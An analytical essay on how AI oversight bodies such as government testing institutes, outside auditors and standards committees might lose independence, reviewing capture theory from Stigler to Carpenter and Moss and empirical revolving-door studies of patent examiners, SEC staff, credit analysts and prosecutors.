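# Observable warning signs that an AI oversight body is losing independence

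## What counts as losing independence, and how could anyone tell?

An AI oversight body is an organisation that tests AI companies' systems, audits the companies, sets standards for them or enforces rules on them. Some are government bodies and others are private. The public benefits from their work only if they are free to reach conclusions that a company, a minister or a funder would dislike. For more than half a century, economists and political scientists have studied how regulators in older industries lose that freedom, mostly under the name of regulatory capture. There is much less research on AI oversight bodies, most of which are only a few years old.

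Government testing institutes examine the most capable AI models before or around their release. The UK government founded one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI can test models and publish its findings, but it cannot make a company hold a model back. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that the first such institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, cannot order a pause or impose a penalty. No British law required testing as of early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

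Outside auditors are private organisations that check a company's models or its safety practices. METR, a Californian non-profit, tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. It sees what a company agrees to show, and its influence depends on what it reports.

A company safety board sits inside or beside the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees can elect some of the company's directors. The trustees can therefore change who decides about a release, but they do not make the decision themselves. Such arrangements are uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on whether their boards had a risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety, and only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25%, at 90% each.

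Standards committees write the technical documents that give laws their detail. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts standards for the EU's AI Act. It cannot punish anyone, but a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. A weak standard therefore makes those requirements easier to meet for every company.

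None of these bodies can take a dangerous model off the market on its own authority. The classic research on capture concerns agencies that could fix prices, grant licences and shut firms out of a trade, so its conclusions do not automatically carry over to AI.

### Capture, from Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

Most accounts start with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He wrote that an industry wants four things from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. It tends to get them because its members are few and each has a lot at stake, while consumers are many and each loses little. ProMarket (2021), the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this explanation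 to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that compact groups organise more easily.

One of Stigler's two worked examples is the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had by the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks and wanted tight limits. Stigler reasoned that railways would mind trucks less where the average rail haul was long, that farmers with trucks would press for looser limits, and that the public would tolerate heavier trucks where the roads were good. He fitted an equation relating each state's weight limit in 1932–33 to those three factors in 1930. For four-wheel trucks, all three were related to the limit as he expected and together accounted for half of the variation among 48 states. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the equation accounted for only a quarter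 of the variation. Stigler called all three variables significant, but road quality had a t-value of 1.15, well short of the usual threshold of about 2.

So the rules roughly tracked economic interests, but that doesn't show that the railways obtained them. Stigler could point directly to the railways' involvement in only a few places, such as Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving two or more railway stations was allowed to carry only half the load of a truck serving one.

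Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket criticizes the article for, among other things, treating regulators as either subservient to business or untouched by it.

The most useful definition for AI bodies comes from two Harvard professors, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say regulation is captured when, as written or as applied, it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By this definition, a rule that enriches a company is not capture if it resulted from a mistake or bureaucratic drift, or was a by-product of something the public wanted. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test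 will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the more common error.

They also drop Stigler's assumption that industry always wants more regulation. They call it corrosive capture when companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most of the recent complaints are of this type.

Their other departure is to treat capture as a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter define the scale formally in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if B − K − C < η, and weak if the regulation is still worth having despite the loss. Suppose a testing scheme brings benefits of 10 and costs 4, and η is zero. Capture would be strong only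 if the loss from industry influence exceeded 6, and the public would then do better to abolish or replace the scheme. On this scale, an agency could act entirely in the industry's service and still count as weakly captured, provided the public still benefited overall.

Carpenter's short essay *Challenges in Measuring Regulatory Capture* defines "strong" and "weak" capture differently from the book. In the essay, capture is strong when industry in effect writes and carries out the policy, intermediate when it pushes policy some way off course, and weak in cases such as the US regulation of medical devices. The same body can therefore rate differently on the two scales. If AI companies designed every test an institute ran, and the tests still caught serious faults, capture would be strong by the essay's definition and weak by the book's. The essay's scale seems better for spotting early trouble,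 because an observer can often find out who is steering a body long before anyone can estimate its net benefit to society.

Both versions need some account of the public interest. As a practical standard, Carpenter suggests using the statute that Congress passed, the President signed and the courts upheld. Capture would then appear as a departure from the statute's intent in the industry's direction. This works tolerably for a drug regulator with a detailed law behind it, but badly for AISI, which has no testing statute. The nearest substitutes are a body's published mandate, a trust's founding documents or an auditor's terms of engagement, all of which those in charge can rewrite more easily than a law.

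### Reward, outlook and political control

The traditional theory explains capture by material self-interest. An agency may depend on the firms it oversees for money, firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) argues that this account is incomplete because regulators also come to share the industry's view of the world without being paid to. He says this happens when they trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, or pick up opinions from their social circle.

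Laboratory experiments support the psychology. In one, officer trainees in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. Kwak's evidence that the same thing happens to regulators is mostly anecdotal. In 2010, a visitor from a bank's own regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, thinking the visitor was from the new consumer protection bureau.

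A shared outlook between regulators and industry is very hard to demonstrate. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, said that the hard part of writing the chapter was separating cultural capture from plain ideology, since officials may simply believe in light regulation. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, accepted critics' objection that it is hard to prove cultural capture happens at all. Regulatory decisions have too many causes, and nobody collects data on social ties such as whose children attend the same school. Cultural capture may still matter, but monitors have only crude proxies for it, such as shared careers.

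Political control is a different kind of loss, in which the body gives up its independence to a government or its leaders. Industry may gain, lose or be indifferent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an AI counterpart to the US board that supervises company auditors. It recommends diverse funding and recognition in several countries to protect that body from government control, and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing businesses to protect it from industry control.

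Political control is hard to define because elected governments are entitled to direct the bodies they fund. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, AISI's mandate changed twice in 15 months, narrowing from broad AI safety to national security, and the new name put issues that civil society groups cared about outside its scope. Openly changing a body's mission is a policy decision, but it becomes a loss of independence if ministers also decide what the testers may find or publish. People have suspected this more of CAISI, the US testing centre founded as the US AI Safety Institute.

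In either case, a body's independence in law, which its founding rules guarantee, can differ from its independence in practice, which is how freely it actually decides. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sketches a new body to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems, and tests that body's independence by who can remove its members and who pays them. Anyone can check these things in documents, but independence in practice is harder to see. In Kwak's account of the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator of savings banks, let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was. The office had rules against weak capital but did not enforce them, a failure that an observer could not have found by reading only its statute.

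### Two catalogues of influence on AI policy

Two groups of researchers have tried to list the ways in which AI companies influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a draft table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most and what was missing. The final table lists 15 mechanisms.

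Agenda-setting (steering which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms) came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as lobbying and private meetings) in 13, academic capture (influence over researchers whom policymakers then consult) in 10, and information management (selectively releasing or withholding facts) in nine. Seven experts mentioned the status of technical experts and executives, and four mentioned donations and gifts. None thought companies were using private threats. The interviewees had a list in front of them, so the counts may partly reflect what was on it.

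Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mainly feared corrosive capture, which leaves rules weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The experts said less about private overseers, though one suspected companies of deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies, and another noted that auditors and company staff speak at the same events.

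In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups and report 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most frequent groups were attempts to shape public discussion and what they call elusion of law, chiefly the breach or strained interpretation of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Much of that second group is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company does not steer its regulator by breaking a privacy law, unless the regulator lets the breach pass because of something the company did.

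The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of articles. The team took 25 from a pool gathered by its own experts and 75 from Reuters coverage around three periods of AI summits and lawmaking between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, while the revolving door (movement of people between overseers and industry) appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two readers labelled each article separately using the same codebook. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44, and none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. A monitoring scheme based on press reports would repeatedly face the same difficulty.

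Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not bear on correlation or cause, and the same is true of the interviews. Both teams started from influence and counted how often people noticed it. A warning sign has to turn up more often in bodies that later lose their independence than in bodies that keep it, and neither study followed any body over time. If companies lobby every oversight body equally hard, lobbying will precede every case of capture but will not help predict which bodies are captured. A mechanism that nearly every expert mentions may even be a poor warning sign, since it will also appear in bodies that stay independent. The catalogues are good sources of candidate warning signs, but someone still has to test them.

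### A low standard of proof

The research on older industries is stronger, but perhaps not by as much as its age would suggest. Carpenter complains in his ProMarket essay that society has never agreed on "the red flags, and the warning signs needed to identify regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, call the field's evidentiary standards "rather low". They say that many studies have found agency decisions in line with industry wishes, but few have shown that capture explains the match.

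In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, that this supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would lean further towards the railways' view as it aged. As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter proves that one interested lawyer expected capture. It doesn't show what the commission did afterwards, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that the commission was captured.

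Later work has a similar gap. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust, and inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but American rules are hard to change in any case, and the public may have liked this one. Stigler went further and recommended deducing a law's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some.

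Carpenter and Moss require three things before anyone claims capture: an account of the public interest specific enough that it could be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and intentional action by the industry strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Very few cases meet all three requirements. The closest in the United States, they think, is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which according to Stigler had not allowed in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, but even there they find the third requirement hard to prove.

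It is also unclear who should do the measuring. Carpenter considers courts unsuited to it, inspectors general too busy, and universities compromised by their dependence on government and corporate money. The worry about universities applies with some force to AI, because many of Wei and colleagues' experts named academic capture. Carpenter would like an executive order to set out criteria and perhaps an index for scoring agencies regularly.

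### Other reasons a decision may please industry

Suppose a government institute drops a demanding test from its programme after talking to an AI developer, and the developer is relieved. Capture would explain the decision, but there are several other possible explanations.

The two sides may have wanted the same outcome. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and later scholars attributed this to quiet pressure from existing stations that wanted no competition. Moss and the researcher Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of such pressure. Every major group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision, partly because it kept costs down. If outside scientists with no tie to the developer also thought the dropped test worthless, the institute's decision would look much the same.

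An oversight body may also side with a developer because the developer had the better argument. Political scientist Nolan McCarty used a theoretical model to show that in complex fields an honest regulator may end up with industry-friendly policy, because it needs information that only industry has. AI is surely such a field. Kwak's banking cases show how hard it is to rule out persuasion. During a lawsuit over Citibank's late fees, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that helped the bank win. Yet one can argue in good faith that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper. One clue is whether a body also listens to others. In 2003 the same office received more than 2,700 letters on two proposals to override state law. Most of the individually written letters opposed the proposals, but the office did not change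 its position on the main point. This suggests that it wasn't listening to its critics, though the number of letters does not measure the quality of their arguments.

Lack of resources is probably a common explanation too. An institute may drop a test because nobody on its staff can run it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook went unpunished for years because enforcers neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to pursue it. But Wei and colleagues also list an agency's lack of funds among the possible results of capture, so it matters who cut the budget and who asked for the cut.

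The pressure may also have come from politicians. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how US mine inspectors responded to accidents and found that political appointees affected enforcement in addition to any effect industry had. Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour industry at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, came from voters and legislators, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile.

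Capture is still a possible explanation, and more than one explanation can be true. A company can honestly persuade an understaffed institute on one test and improperly pressure it over the next. Because the other explanations are also possible, anyone alleging capture has to show what the company did and that the decision would probably have been different without it.

### What a good test needs

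A study that could establish a warning sign needs a benchmark, a comparison group, and a sign that someone measured before the outcome.

The benchmark is the decision the body ought to have made. It has to rest on what people knew at the time because, as Kwak argues, bad outcomes are not proof of bad policy, and a negligent rule can also happen to turn out well. The benchmark is the weakest part for AI. Wei and colleagues collected 14 distinct goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of their 17 interviews, but the experts diverged on the other goals, so two honest observers could disagree about whether an institute had drifted.

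The comparison group consists of similar bodies, or similar officials within one body, that did not show the sign. Without this group, nobody can know whether the sign is specific to bodies losing independence or is normal. Even with it, another factor may cause both the sign and the leniency. For example, an industry boom can draw officials into private jobs and also swamp the agency with work, and a careless researcher would blame the job moves for the slack enforcement.

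Some warning signs are leading, meaning an observer can see them before the body's decisions change, while others are lagging and appear only in the decisions or their results. A new source of income, for example, shows in the body's accounts before it has had time to affect any report. A fall in the number of critical reports is a lagging sign, and it means either that the body has already lost independence or that the companies have improved. Leading signs leave time to act but are weaker evidence that independence has been lost.

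Stigler's truck study meets these requirements better than its reputation might suggest. It compared 48 states and measured the railways' interests two years before the weight limits. But it had no benchmark for a fair limit and little record of what the railways did.

Even a study that modest is not yet possible for AI bodies, because there are too few of them, their powers differ too much, and hardly any has a long enough record of decisions. The usable evidence comes from finance, pharmaceuticals, telecoms and auditing, where researchers have been able to compare hundreds of officials or firms over many years. Most of the public overseers in those fields could fine a company or refuse it a licence, whereas an institute like AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. *Signals in the Noise* cites that dependence as a capture risk in its own right, and the risk would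 exist from the day such an institute opened, before any warning sign could appear.

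## Do job moves between overseers and industry predict leniency?

People who oversee an industry often go on to work in it, and many came from it. This revolving door is one of the few possible warning signs that researchers have been able to test on hundreds of officials at a time, because job moves leave records. The results conflict, sometimes within a single agency.

### Two predictions

According to the leniency hypothesis, officials go easy on companies that may later hire them. They could do this without a secret deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) point out in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that an official who hopes for a job offer already has a reason not to annoy the people who could make it.

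The schooling hypothesis predicts the opposite, that officials enforce harder or build up complex rules to prove their worth to future employers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to two theoretical papers from 1995, one by Che and one by Salant. In Che's model, an official can invest either in technical expertise or in contacts inside the agency, and the better investment depends on what employers want. A law firm that needs expertise will look for a capable enforcer, but one that wants contacts may prefer a more lenient official.

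Zheng suggests in *The revolving door* that officials may also be tough out of self-interest, to enlarge the market for the services they will sell after leaving. Wider powers, vaguer standards and more complicated rules all make former officials more useful to industry. An overseer that becomes stricter for this reason is not necessarily serving the public better.

If the leniency hypothesis is right, officials who later leave for industry should make more lenient decisions, especially about their eventual employers and in years when industry is hiring. If the schooling hypothesis is right, they should make tougher decisions in work that employers can see. Both can be true of the same official, who may be strict with companies in general but lenient with a future employer. A study that averages over all of an official's cases can miss this difference.

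### Favours for the next employer

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners cannot easily choose a favoured firm's strongest applications.

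Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure adjusts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them but did not. Tabakovic and Wollmann used other firms in the eventual employer's ZIP code as a stand-in for these, and found grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher.

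Two further tests count against the explanation that examiners simply admired certain firms, and approved their applications and later joined them for that reason. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, and there is no obvious reason for admiration to follow the business cycle. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

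The favours seem to have lowered patent quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Overall, though, the patents these examiners granted received 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted, so they may have been better than average at the rest of their work.

Credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show a similar split. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. Analysts who left to work for a firm they rated had inflated that firm's rating before they moved, but not the ratings of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is modest.

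Kempf (2016), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 credit analysts from 2000 to 2009. Those who later moved to investment banks were more accurate than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time, but not on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. Kempf (2017), a later version of the same paper, adds that accuracy improved an analyst's chances of a bank job, while optimism helped only at banks whose issues the analyst had recently rated. Monitoring based only on the number of departures to banks would therefore have flagged some of the most accurate analysts.

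Federal prosecutors who later left for private practice tended to be more lenient than those who didn't. In *From Prosecutor to Partner*, Miller and Curry (2026) traced 1,053 prosecutors who handled 1,588 corporate cases between 2001 and mid-2025, of whom 460 left for private practice. The money is a strong attraction, since a prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while equity partners in top law firms earn about $1.9 million. Miller and Curry counted an outcome as lenient if the case ended without a guilty plea or a trial, for example through an agreement not to prosecute. With other factors held equal, they estimated a 37% chance of a lenient outcome under prosecutors who later left for private practice and 30% under the others. In cases where a large law firm defended the company, fines averaged $49,000 under prosecutors who later left and $147,000 under the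 others.

Prosecutors do not receive cases at random, so those who later left may have had weaker ones. To check, Miller and Curry looked at the 6% of cases in which defendants under the same docket number received different outcomes. The prosecutors who later left were still 6 percentage points more lenient. But the extra leniency in outcomes when a large law firm was involved was not statistically significant. Miller and Curry also accept that they cannot tell whether these prosecutors became more lenient to win jobs or were more lenient from the start.

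### Pay kept just below a legal limit

These studies can only identify officials who leave after they have gone, which is too late for a warning. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) describes a way to detect officials' interest in private jobs while they are still in post.

They relied on section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. For one year after senior federal staff leave, that section bars them from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf and from representing or advising foreign entities. Staff count as senior, and face these restrictions, only if their base pay reaches a limit, which was $172,400 in 2021.

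Officials who care about outside jobs may turn down a promotion or a raise to stay below the limit. The pay records would then show a surplus of people just under the limit and a shortage just above it. If no officials cared about outside jobs, the number of people at each salary should change smoothly around the limit.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained federal payroll records for 2004 to 2021 through freedom-of-information requests and examined 166 agencies separately. They grouped staff into $1,000 pay bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, excluding the bands around the salary limit and allowing for clusters at the top of ordinary pay grades. The curve estimates how many people would have earned each salary without the limit. They then extended the excluded zone upwards until the number of people missing above the limit matched the surplus below it. The distance from the limit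 to the top of this zone is the largest pay cut anyone accepted to avoid the restriction. The proportion of expected people missing from the zone above the limit is the share who acted strategically.

In the simplest version of the model, the largest fraction of pay an official will give up is λθτ/(r − μ). Here λ is the yearly rate at which private offers arrive, θ is the appeal of a private job relative to the public one, τ is the fraction of private earnings that the restriction destroys, r is the official's discount rate and μ is the growth rate of pay. If λ is 0.1, θ is 2, τ is 0.02 and r − μ is 0.06, the official would give up as much as 6.7% of salary. This fraction rises when offers are more frequent or more attractive, so a larger cluster below the limit suggests that officials have better outside prospects.

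Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant clusters in 33 agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US stock markets, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator. On average across the 33, the largest pay sacrifice was about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary, and 49% of staff acted strategically. They apply that percentage to all staff at these agencies, but they could measure it only among people whose pay would otherwise have been just above the limit. When they repeated the analysis with a false limit $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster.

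The SEC provided a further test because many of its staff were exempt from the restriction until April 2014. According to POGO's *SEC to Close Revolving Door Loophole*, the exemption let certain employees lobby the agency straight after leaving. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no significant cluster of SEC salaries under the limit before 2014 and a clear one afterwards.

They also used the same change to study conduct, looking at 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the limit at some time between 2010 and 2017. From 2014, lawyers just above the limit had less to gain from a private job than lawyers just below it. Those above the limit increased their enforcement relative to those below, and were more likely to bring fraud cases and contested cases. The schooling hypothesis predicts the opposite, so this result supports the leniency hypothesis.

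However, the result depends on a small group, because 94% of the lawyers in the sample were below the limit after the change, up from 64% before it. The few who remained above it may have had little interest in private work, and were perhaps more committed enforcers to begin with.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that the 33 agencies with clusters impose about 15% fewer regulations than the others, but the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, agencies with clusters are more likely to be able to write rules without White House review and file lawsuits without the Justice Department. This greater legal independence from politicians may make their staff more attractive to industry.

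### Future leavers who were tougher

Other studies found that officials who later moved to industry were stricter. deHaan and colleagues studied the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

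SEC lawyers who left for law firms of any kind had obtained larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. Those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers whose firms were in the middle of the range of specialisation, those whose firms were at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. On a few measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff, where contacts should matter most.

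SEC lawyers with good job prospects in the private sector were tough in one study and lenient in another, but the studies covered different periods and examined different decisions. deHaan and colleagues, who found toughness, could see only cases that the SEC had already filed, and they warn that favours might instead affect which cases it brings. Kalmenovitz and colleagues, who found leniency, measured how much enforcement each lawyer initiated. A lawyer who brought few cases but fought them hard would fit both findings.

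The evidence on bank supervisors is less direct. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published CVs to follow US bank regulators and found that more left for the private sector during booms. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the paper also found more movement between the sectors when enforcement was intense. This fits the schooling hypothesis, because supervisors may gain the most valuable experience when their agency is busy. But banks under pressure would want help from former supervisors regardless of how strict they had been. A rise in departures is therefore hard to interpret, particularly because patent examiners favoured their future employers most during booms.

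Agency heads who move between government and industry tend to be stricter. In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Their summary gives the sample as about 500 heads in one place and 1,338 in another. Heads who worked in the private sector both before and after their term took more enforcement actions and managed more rules, and more complex ones, than other heads. Duchin and colleagues conclude that these heads were building a reputation for competence. Zheng's theory would explain the complex rules equally well, and neither explanation shows that the public benefited from them. Politics may also play a part, since heads moved between the sectors more often when the presidency changed party.

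Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite two older studies of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, as finding no pro-industry bias there (Gormley 1979; Cohen 1986). The agency's commissioners decide by vote, so none of them can quietly do a favour as a patent examiner can.

### Influence after leaving, loyalty on arrival

A company may also benefit from a former official's work after the move. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio examined 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms to identify those who had worked at any of 187 US agencies. Firms were almost twice as likely to win government contracts after appointing a former official. They found no systematic evidence that officials had traded contracts for jobs, which should have led firms to win more contracts before the appointment.

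But contracts signed after an appointment were also more than twice as likely to end in a renegotiation that raised the price. In a summary of their research, Emery and Faccio put the cost to taxpayers at nearly $30 billion between 2000 and 2018. Government purchasing differs from oversight, but former officials of an oversight body could use their knowledge of that body in much the same way. A monitor who looked only for favours granted before officials moved to industry would miss this.

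The concern about people who arrive from industry is that they will stay loyal to a past employer. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) studied SEC staff who review companies' financial statements. Toynbee explains in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that SEC accountants who used to work for an accounting firm, such as Deloitte, were less likely to detect errors in statements that firm had audited. The reviewers had no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with the company or its auditor, and the bias faded as they gained several years of experience at the SEC. Toynbee doesn't say how large the bias was. The finding resembles what Kwak called cultural capture, but it is based on a systematic comparison, whereas Kwak relied mostly on anecdotes.

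deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Their sample was small, with 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, and they compared results across all defendants. A weakness for one former employer's clients could easily disappear in that average.

### Which moves are worth counting

The table separates how officials treated a specific employer from how they performed overall.

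| Officials | Treatment of a future or former employer | Work overall |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | More grants, of lower quality | Patents cited more often than colleagues' |
| Credit analysts (Kempf) | No more accurate than colleagues | More accurate than colleagues |
| Prosecutors (Miller and Curry) | Lower fines where a large law firm defended | More lenient |
| SEC filing reviewers (Toynbee) | Fewer errors found in a former employer's audits | Not reported |
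| SEC trial lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Not the main comparison | Tougher, if they joined specialist firms |
| Agency heads (Duchin and colleagues) | Not compared | Stricter, with more complex rules |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared. They generally found some loss of rigour when they examined how an official treated a specific employer or a likely type of employer. But when they looked at all of an official's work, officials who later left often did as well as their colleagues or better. The prosecutors are the main exception.

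How much discretion officials have and how visible their decisions are probably matter too. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval of patent decisions as mostly a rubber stamp, and one generous grant among thousands attracts little attention. Miller and Curry similarly argue that favours to large law firms showed up more clearly in fines than in case outcomes because supervisors and journalists notice how a case ends, but the size of a fine is a technical matter. Charging a chief executive or writing a major rule is much more public, so officials can use it to show their ability.

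Seniority may matter mainly because senior people do more visible work. Agency heads were strict and junior patent examiners were lenient, but the SEC lawyers near the pay limit were not junior and apparently not strict either. The type of employer does not fully explain the differences, since patent examiners, prosecutors and SEC trial lawyers all left for law firms, yet only the SEC lawyers were tougher. Firms that specialise in fighting the SEC may particularly value courtroom skill, which lawyers can best demonstrate by fighting hard, but none of these studies tests this directly.

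A total count of departures is therefore a poor warning sign. Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found 495 people with government experience among 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the sector they worked on in government, so the total was almost four times the number of moves that might involve a conflict.

It makes more sense to count cases in which someone joins a company, or a firm that represents it, soon after making decisions about that company, and cases in which recent arrivals review their former employers. In both cases, it is best to compare the person's decisions about that company with their decisions about other companies, because this allows for differences in ability and temperament. Departures are a lagging sign because they become visible only after the official has made the relevant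 decisions, while arrivals are a leading sign because the body knows from the first day where its new reviewer used to work.

### What cooling-off rules can do

Governments try to limit these conflicts with cooling-off periods and related rules. In the United States, Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains, former officials may not represent private clients in matters they handled in government, and serving officials must step aside from matters involving a company while negotiating a job with it. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, former officials may never contact their old agency about matters they worked on personally, and must wait two years to contact it about other matters that were under their responsibility in their final year of service. Former senior staff may not contact it about any matter for one year.

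These rules restrict contact more than employment. A former SEC lawyer under the one-year bar can join a firm that defends clients against the SEC and advise its lawyers behind the scenes, but cannot take part in a meeting with SEC staff. The rules address the kind of influence Emery and Faccio found. They reduce leniency before departure only indirectly, by making the next job less valuable.

A pay limit also encourages people to avoid the restriction. A 2025 article by Elisa Wirsching, summarised by PoliSciData, found similar behaviour among US congressional staff, who adjusted their employment to avoid a restriction that depended on earnings. In ProMarket, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that lengthening the one-year bar to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Abolishing the bar would raise leniency by 1.7%. Doubling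 the chance that a lenient regulator is caught and reprimanded would halve leniency but reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1%. Their estimates all come from a model that assumes leniency improves an official's private-sector pay, so they are not further evidence that it does.

Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think their results alone justify new restrictions, which could deter talented people from joining the patent office. A strict cooling-off rule is therefore weak evidence that a body is independent, but a new exemption is worth noticing because it makes staff more useful to companies immediately after they leave.

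### Job moves at AI oversight bodies

AI testing resembles both groups of cases. AISI and METR examine models from a handful of leading developers, which are also obvious future employers for their testers. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how the examiner treated many other firms. A tester who hoped to work at any one of the main developers might be lenient with all of them, and comparing the tester's treatment of different developers would then not reveal the leniency.

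The schooling hypothesis is also plausible here. Testers build their reputations by finding faults, and finding a new way around a model's safeguards shows a skill that developers want. If the pattern from other fields holds, testers would be toughest in the work they publish and more likely to be lenient in less visible decisions, such as which tests to drop or how firmly to word private feedback to a company.

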